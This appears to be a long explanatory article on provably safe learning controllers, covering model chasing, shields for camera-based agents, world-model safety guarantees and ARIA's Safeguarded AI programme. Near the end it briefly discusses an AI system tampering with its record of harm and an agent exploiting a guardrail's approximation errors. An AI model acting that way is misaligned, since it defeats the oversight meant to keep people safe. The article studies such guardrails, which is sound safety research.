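If the consistent sets are convex, designing the selection rule is a geometry problem. Each set lies inside the previous one, and the algorithm must choose a point in each while keeping its total movement as small as possible. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the general version, convex body chasing, as a tension between adaptivity and stability. For a single parameter, the midpoint of the interval works well. With n parameters, a generalised midpoint called the Steiner point gives γ = n/2, while always moving to the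 nearest consistent point gives a proven γ of (n − 1)·n^((n+1)/2). For ten parameters these are 5 and about 2.8 million, so the two rules have very different mistake bounds. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (2026) applies the same geometry to an optimisation problem, with a factor that grows only like √(d log(1+d)) in d dimensions. For nonconvex consistent sets, Ho and colleagues prove a weaker theorem whose bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

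The method was tested in simulation on a cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, with 900 combinations of mass, length and friction. Within 12 seconds, a controller given the true parameters had succeeded in 99% of cases and the learning controller in 80%. The figures were 100% and 95% after 30 seconds, and 100% for both after 50 seconds. *Robust Online Voltage Control with an Unknown Grid Topology* (2022) and *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) later applied the theorem to power grids whose layout is unknown to the controller.

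### The least that ignorance can cost

A limit on the number of mistakes does not limit their size. Ho and colleagues prove a separate bound on the state, but this bound grows exponentially with the initial uncertainty. For the scalar system with |w| ≤ 1, a between −2 and 2, and x starting at zero, the bound on |x| is about 86.

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates that if a lies between −Δ and Δ, the smallest peak any controller can guarantee for this system is exactly 1 + Δ, which is 3 in the example.

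No controller can do better. The first disturbance can move x from 0 to 1, and since x was zero, the controller learns nothing about a from this. Whatever u it then chooses, one of the values a = 2 and a = −2 pushes the state in the same direction as u, and the next disturbance can add another 1, so |x| reaches at least 3.

The controller u = −âx achieves this value if â is always the midpoint of the consistent interval. The uncertainty about the next state is the interval's length times |x|, a product Ho calls the exposure. With the midpoint, the next |x| is at most half the exposure plus 1. Ho proves that the exposure never exceeds 2Δ, because a large x makes the next reading more informative. If x reaches 3 in the example, only a = 2 is consistent with the data, and |x| never exceeds 1 afterward.

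The midpoint controller never experiments, and an experiment at the start would make its guarantee worse. A test input of 0.5 at x = 0 lets the first disturbance push the state to 1.5, and the worst peak rises from 3 to 4. The experiments in active µlearning can still be worthwhile. If the safety limit is 4, the test stays within it, and learning the value of a sooner may earn more reward. Ho's result concerns only the worst peak, and he cites work by Rantzer (2025) in which the best controller for an accumulated cost does experiment.

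The result also depends on a being constant. If a can take any value between −Δ and Δ at each step, no controller can keep x bounded when Δ is 1 or more, because past readings don't help predict the next a. Ho notes that when systems change over time, as in *Online Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2023), the consistent sets are no longer nested, so the selection rule has to solve the general chasing problem, which is harder.

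### Trusting one model or obeying all of them

In the scalar system, the same action can suit one model and guard against all the remaining ones. The midpoint controller acts as if a were equal to â, and its action also minimises the largest |x| that any remaining value of a could produce.

On the train, the two approaches differ because the most dangerous model is at the edge of the range. With braking rates from 1 to 4 m/s², a controller that assumes the midpoint of 2.5 can accelerate when it should brake, like the one that used the average rate, and run past e. Because the train cannot reverse, every later step is also a mistake, so the number of mistakes is infinite. This doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues' theorem, which requires a control design that makes only finitely many mistakes from any starting state. No such design exists for a train that may start too close to e to stop.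 A finite-mistake guarantee is useful when the system can recover from its mistakes, as when a motor raises a fallen pole, but not when a mistake can cause a collision.

Requiring every action to be safe under all the models is meant to prevent any violation, but it makes the controller cautious. The train standing 2.5 m before e could not move, because accelerating was unsafe under B = 1. A controller that assumed B = 2.5 would start the train at once. The train would then stop safely if the true braking rate were 2 m/s², but half a metre past e if it were 1 m/s².

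The cautious approach must also ensure that at least one action remains safe under all the candidates at once. In Ho's system with Δ = 2, let the safety limit be |x| ≤ 3. An action u is then safe for the next step under a given a if |ax + u| is at most 2, which leaves room for a disturbance of 1. At x = 0.5, before anything is known about a, the action u = 1 is safe for every a. If the next reading is 1.8, the remaining values of a run from −0.4 to 2. Safety now requires u to be at least −1.28 if a is −0.4 and at most −1.6 if a is 2, so no action is safe under both.

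Every step up to this point was safe under all the candidate models, as with the car on the narrowing road. If the controller had chosen the midpoint action u = 0, Ho's limit on the exposure would have guaranteed a common safe action at the next step. Fulton and Platzer assume that a permitted action always exists. Even in this one-dimensional system, that assumption holds only if the controller rules out some actions that pass every model's check for the next step.

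### What was new in 2019

Like Fulton and Platzer's method, robust adaptive model predictive control acts on all remaining models. The controller plans several steps ahead and optimises for the worst case over every parameter still consistent with the data. Ho cites a version that Lorenzen and colleagues published in 2019. He says the guarantees of these methods require a single fixed controller that stabilises the system for every parameter in the initial set. In the scalar system this means Δ < 1. Full braking has a similar role for the train.

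Fulton and Platzer combined these ideas with machine-checked proofs about hybrid programs and with reinforcement learning. Their candidate models can differ in kind, as the models of stationary and moving obstacles do, and don't have to be points in one parameter range. A µlearning agent can also learn from rewards alone, whereas robust adaptive control usually optimises a cost function that engineers have written down.

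In other respects, the 2019 method was behind the control theory of its time. Set-membership identification already handled bounded disturbances and continuous parameters, while µlearning as published used exact monitors and a finite list of models. Fulton and Platzer also assumed that some action was safe under every candidate model, whereas robust control methods construct such an action. Feng and colleagues addressed all three limitations in 2025, for systems where an expert can write the equations and find an invariant.

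## Can the method handle camera images and environments without known equations?

Every monitor so far takes numbers such as position and speed as its input. A camera supplies a grid of pixels, and the train's equations don't describe how pixels change when the train brakes. Before a monitor can use an image, another program has to work out where things are.

### From pixels to positions

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, put a trained object detector between the camera and the controller monitor. One cycle runs like this:

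```
1. the agent receives the whole image and proposes an action
2. the detector turns the same image into a list of objects and positions
3. the controller monitor checks the action against those positions
4. if the check fails, the shield picks at random from the actions that pass
5. the system carries out the action, and the agent learns from the result
```

The detector needs only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. Hunt and colleagues made training images by pasting the objects onto the background in random places. For each small block of an image, the detector estimates the probability that an object of a given kind has its centre there. It reports an object where this probability is at least 50% and no neighbouring block has a higher one.

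Only objects that matter for safety need a detector. The agent sees the full image, so it can learn to pursue rewards that the monitor does not model. The random choice in step 4 also helps the agent learn. If the shield always substituted the same action, the agent could not distinguish a forbidden action from its substitute and would have no reason to avoid proposing the forbidden one. Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

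### What the proof covers

The safety argument assumes that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one. In the paper's introductory example, the detected positions of the vehicle and the obstacle may each be off by ε/2, so the distance between them may be off by ε, and the guard subtracts ε from the measured distance. At 10 m/s, with A = B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train had to be at least 47 m from e before it could accelerate. If a camera measures that distance by locating a marker at e, and ε = 1 m, the measured distance must be at least 48 m. The speed still comes from a separate sensor, as in the experiments by Hunt and colleagues.

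This margin alone does not meet the theorem's conditions, which also require the detected positions to change between images only as the plant allows. Detection errors that vary between images break this requirement. Suppose the camera shows 48 m when the true distance is 47 m. The train accelerates for a second, covers 11 m and reaches 12 m/s, which leaves exactly the 36 m it needs to stop. If the camera now shows 35 m, the margin reduces this to 34 m. In the paper's example even full braking has to pass the guard, so no action is left for step 4. Braking would still be safe, and the engineers can avoid the problem by always permitting it. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors for noisy sensors handle such errors explicitly.

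Hunt and colleagues use no model monitor. They assume that the environment model is accurate and leave learning or repairing it to future work, so their system never falsifies a model. Candidate models could be added, but imprecise position readings from the camera would slow down falsification. In its first second of braking from 10 m/s, a train would travel 8, 9 or 9.5 m under the candidates B = 4, 2 and 1. If the camera were the only sensor and each position reading could be off by 1 m, a measured 9 m would fit all three. If B = 2 and the readings happened to be exact, ruling out B = 1 would take three seconds, when the predicted distances are 21 and 25.5 m.

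### Errors that the bound leaves out

A detector can also miss an obstacle. The shield checks an action only against detected objects, so an obstacle that the detector gives a 49% probability doesn't restrict the action. The action passes because there is nothing to check it against, as happens when the candidate set is empty.

Hunt and colleagues call their assumption of bounded errors strong because there is no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound, and no convincing evidence that bounded errors describe all the ways modern detectors fail. In a preprint a year earlier, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) had called the same assumption and three others "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy".

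### Four simulated tests

The experiments compared the shielded agent with an unshielded one trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the first environment, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. The second is a cruise control, and in the third a vehicle has to reach a goal between obstacles. The fourth tempts the agent to cheat. It earns reward for clearing up litter, and hitting an obstacle replaces the obstacle with more litter. The preprint by Hunt and colleagues reports these medians over at least four training runs:

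| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses and circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clearing litter | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The shield barely reduced reward, and in the cruise control task the shielded agent received far more than the unshielded one. Neither agent learned the last two tasks well, so those rewards are weak evidence of how much a shield would reduce a competent agent's reward. The images were also easy, because each object looked like the single picture from which the detector had learned it. Images from a real camera can include rain, glare and partly hidden obstacles.

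### Measuring the perception error

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes how to bound perception errors with conformal prediction, which Kwon and colleagues used for predicted motion. For the train, engineers could photograph the marker from 999 known distances and record the error in each distance estimate. For a permitted failure rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that is 3 m, the next estimate is within 3 m of the true distance with a probability of at least 99%, and the shield permits acceleration only if it is safe at every distance within 3 m of the estimate.

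This approach can also cover missed objects if the engineers count each miss as an infinite error. The margin stays finite as long as large errors and misses together are rare enough in the sample.

However, the 99% applies to a single image. A train that takes one image per second could get 36 bad readings an hour. To keep the total failure probability for the hour at 1% by adding up the risks, the engineers could allow only one failure in 360,000 images, and they would then need at least 359,999 test images to get a finite margin. *Conformal Safety Shielding* points to work by Yang and colleagues on bounds that hold at all times at once. Neither kind of bound helps if the test images all come from clear days and the train runs in fog.

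*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses another kind of model for imperfect perception, an interval POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the controller never sees the true state, only observations whose probabilities depend on that state. In an interval POMDP, these probabilities are known only to within a range. For example, if a detector missed 3 of 1,000 obstacles in independent tests, its true miss rate is between about 0.06% and 0.9% with 95% confidence. A shield that assumes a miss rate of 0.9% does not rely on the measured 0.3% being exact.

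### World models for general AI systems

Better perception does not help where nobody can write down the plant. A household robot, a medical adviser or a program that designs molecules acts on people and living cells, for which engineers have no equations like the train's. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose to give such systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three components, which also appear in the train's proof:

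| Component | Train | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| World model: what an action would do | the plant's equations | how molecular structure relates to disease |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | x ≤ e | reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen |
| Verifier: evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | KeYmaera X | a proof, or a bound on the probability of accepting a dangerous sequence |

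The specification also becomes hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank learned black-box simulators near the bottom of their scale for world models, models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models verified as sound simplifications of physical law higher still. For complex environments, they expect machine learning to produce much of the model, perhaps as programs that people can read.

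Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Knightian uncertainty is a set of possibilities without probabilities, such as the braking rates of 4, 2 and 1 m/s² in µlearning's candidate set. They suggest Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour. The model lists what a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in each case. Fulton and Platzer treated their pedestrian this way.

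The proposal also includes runtime checks. If observations suggest that the world model is wrong, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. In the self-driving car example, the backup enforces fewer safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Like the train's reserve model, the backup can guarantee nothing once the system has left the states it covers.

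### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what a verifier could do with many probabilistic world models, which they call theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which observations update to a posterior probability. A theory's probability rises if it predicted the observations better than the other theories did. The question is how likely an action is to cause harm under the true theory, which nobody can identify.

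Suppose noisy readings have given the braking rates 2, 4 and 1 m/s² posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and accelerating now would carry the train past e only if the rate is 1 m/s². Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 2%, but the risk is 100% if the true rate is 1 m/s².

Bengio and colleagues therefore use the worst prediction among the theories that are plausible enough. They sort the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if

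its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it).

With α = 5%, the theory with a rate of 1 m/s² would need a posterior of 5%, so it drops out and the calculated risk is zero. With α = 1%, it stays and the calculated risk is 100%. The theorem determines which α is small enough:

if α < δ × (prior of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any kept theory predicts.

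If the three rates start out equally likely and δ is 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 1.67%. It therefore applies when α is 1%, the setting that forbids the acceleration, but not when α is 5%.

The proof tracks 1/p, where p is the posterior of the true theory. On average, 1/p never rises. For example, suppose two theories are equally likely, and the true one gives a certain reading a probability of 80% while the false one gives it 40%. If the reading occurs, p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and otherwise it falls to 1/4. The average of 1/p afterwards is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, p never falls below δ times its starting value. This bound is greater than α, and the posteriors add up to 1, so in that case the true theory always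 passes the test for staying in.

The rest of the safety argument is the same as for µlearning. It assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero, much as µlearning assumes that the candidate set contains an accurate model. The Bayesian assumption is stronger in one respect, because the true theory must assign the right probability to every observation. A model in µlearning can be accurate without any probabilities, for example if it allows any braking from 1 to 4 m/s². µlearning removes models permanently, but here a theory that drops out can return when later readings favour it.

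The designers also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior before they can choose α. Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but leaves less prior probability for each. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, so a theory that wrongly predicts harm can block an action for a long time.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average reward of each arm, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and a guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated risk is above a limit. The episode ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms,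 but a train controller can't stop choosing actions while the train is moving.

Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended strongly on α. The guardrail rejected few arms when α was close to 1, and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like a simple one that uses the average risk over all theories, with sometimes more explosions and sometimes fewer.

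The theorem applies only when α is very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a δ of 5% requires α to be below 0.005%, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.1%. In a separate test, high values of α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of arms that were 50% likely to explode. The limit on risk per action also matters. Even when given the true theory, a guardrail that allowed a 10% risk per step let many episodes end in explosions, because 25 such steps carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A safety budget for the whole run, as Feng and colleagues use, would prevent this.

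### Can any set of models cover people and biology?

The main objection to these proposals is that the world may be too complex to model adequately, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection and concede part of it. They doubt that engineers can hand-write accurate enough models for systems that deal with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems. A model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would, they say, be a general artificial intelligence. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

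The observation that rules out a wrong model may also come too late. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of seeing no case, so it is unlikely to rule out a model in which the drug is harmless. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 suffer liver failure before the evidence is clear. A controller could avoid this by approving a drug only if every plausible model predicts it is safe, but some plausible model predicts rare harm from almost any new drug, so the controller would approve almost none. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open problems. Simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm, and nobody has yet established a limit on how much this would hamper the system.

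Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty, with a weaker guarantee when the uncertainty is greater. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The calculation is sound, but it requires knowing ε, and the critics doubt that anyone can know it for models of people or biology.

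Listing possible human actions without probabilities avoids this problem but brings back excessive caution. A pedestrian on the kerb, one metre from a car's path, who might step out at 2 m/s could be in the way within half a second. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² would have to slow to 2 m/s to be able to stop in that time. Human drivers pass pedestrians much faster because they judge the probability of someone stepping out to be low.

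Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good reason to think such models can exist, but not that people could read them or prove anything about them. A system can also do harm because its model is wrong.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that outsiders can challenge them. That seems right, and it is an advantage over testing alone, though the explicit beliefs may still be false.

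The Bayesian bound partly addresses the problem of late evidence, because it can block an action before any harm occurs and keeps blocking it until the theories that predict harm have become implausible. Bengio and colleagues apply it to an AI system that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts the harm that really happens, and another predicts the harm that the record will show. As long as the record is correct, no observation can separate them, so with a small enough α both almost certainly stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid even the first attempt. Using the bound in practice, though, would require computing posteriors over enormous numbers of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate these posteriors, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the approximation errors.

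### Where the programmes stand

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to develop this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* originally stated the programme's goal as quantitative safety guarantees for advanced AI. Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to do the machine learning research.

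The programme changed course in November 2025. As ARIA (2025) explains in an interview, it stopped selecting a team for Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the abilities they had wanted the team to develop, and thought they would probably have chosen nobody. Since then ARIA has expanded Technical Area 1 and turned towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Dalrymple has handed over leadership to Nora Ammann, who is named as director in her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

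These projects can show whether AI reduces the work of proof enough for large systems, but they will show little about modelling people or biology, because software comes much closer to having a known plant. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how to translate a program safely from one language to another, using a world model that consists of the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Engineers can write both down, although the list may be incomplete. For example, a proof that covers an attacker who sends malicious messages does not cover one who works out a secret key by measuring the chip's power consumption.
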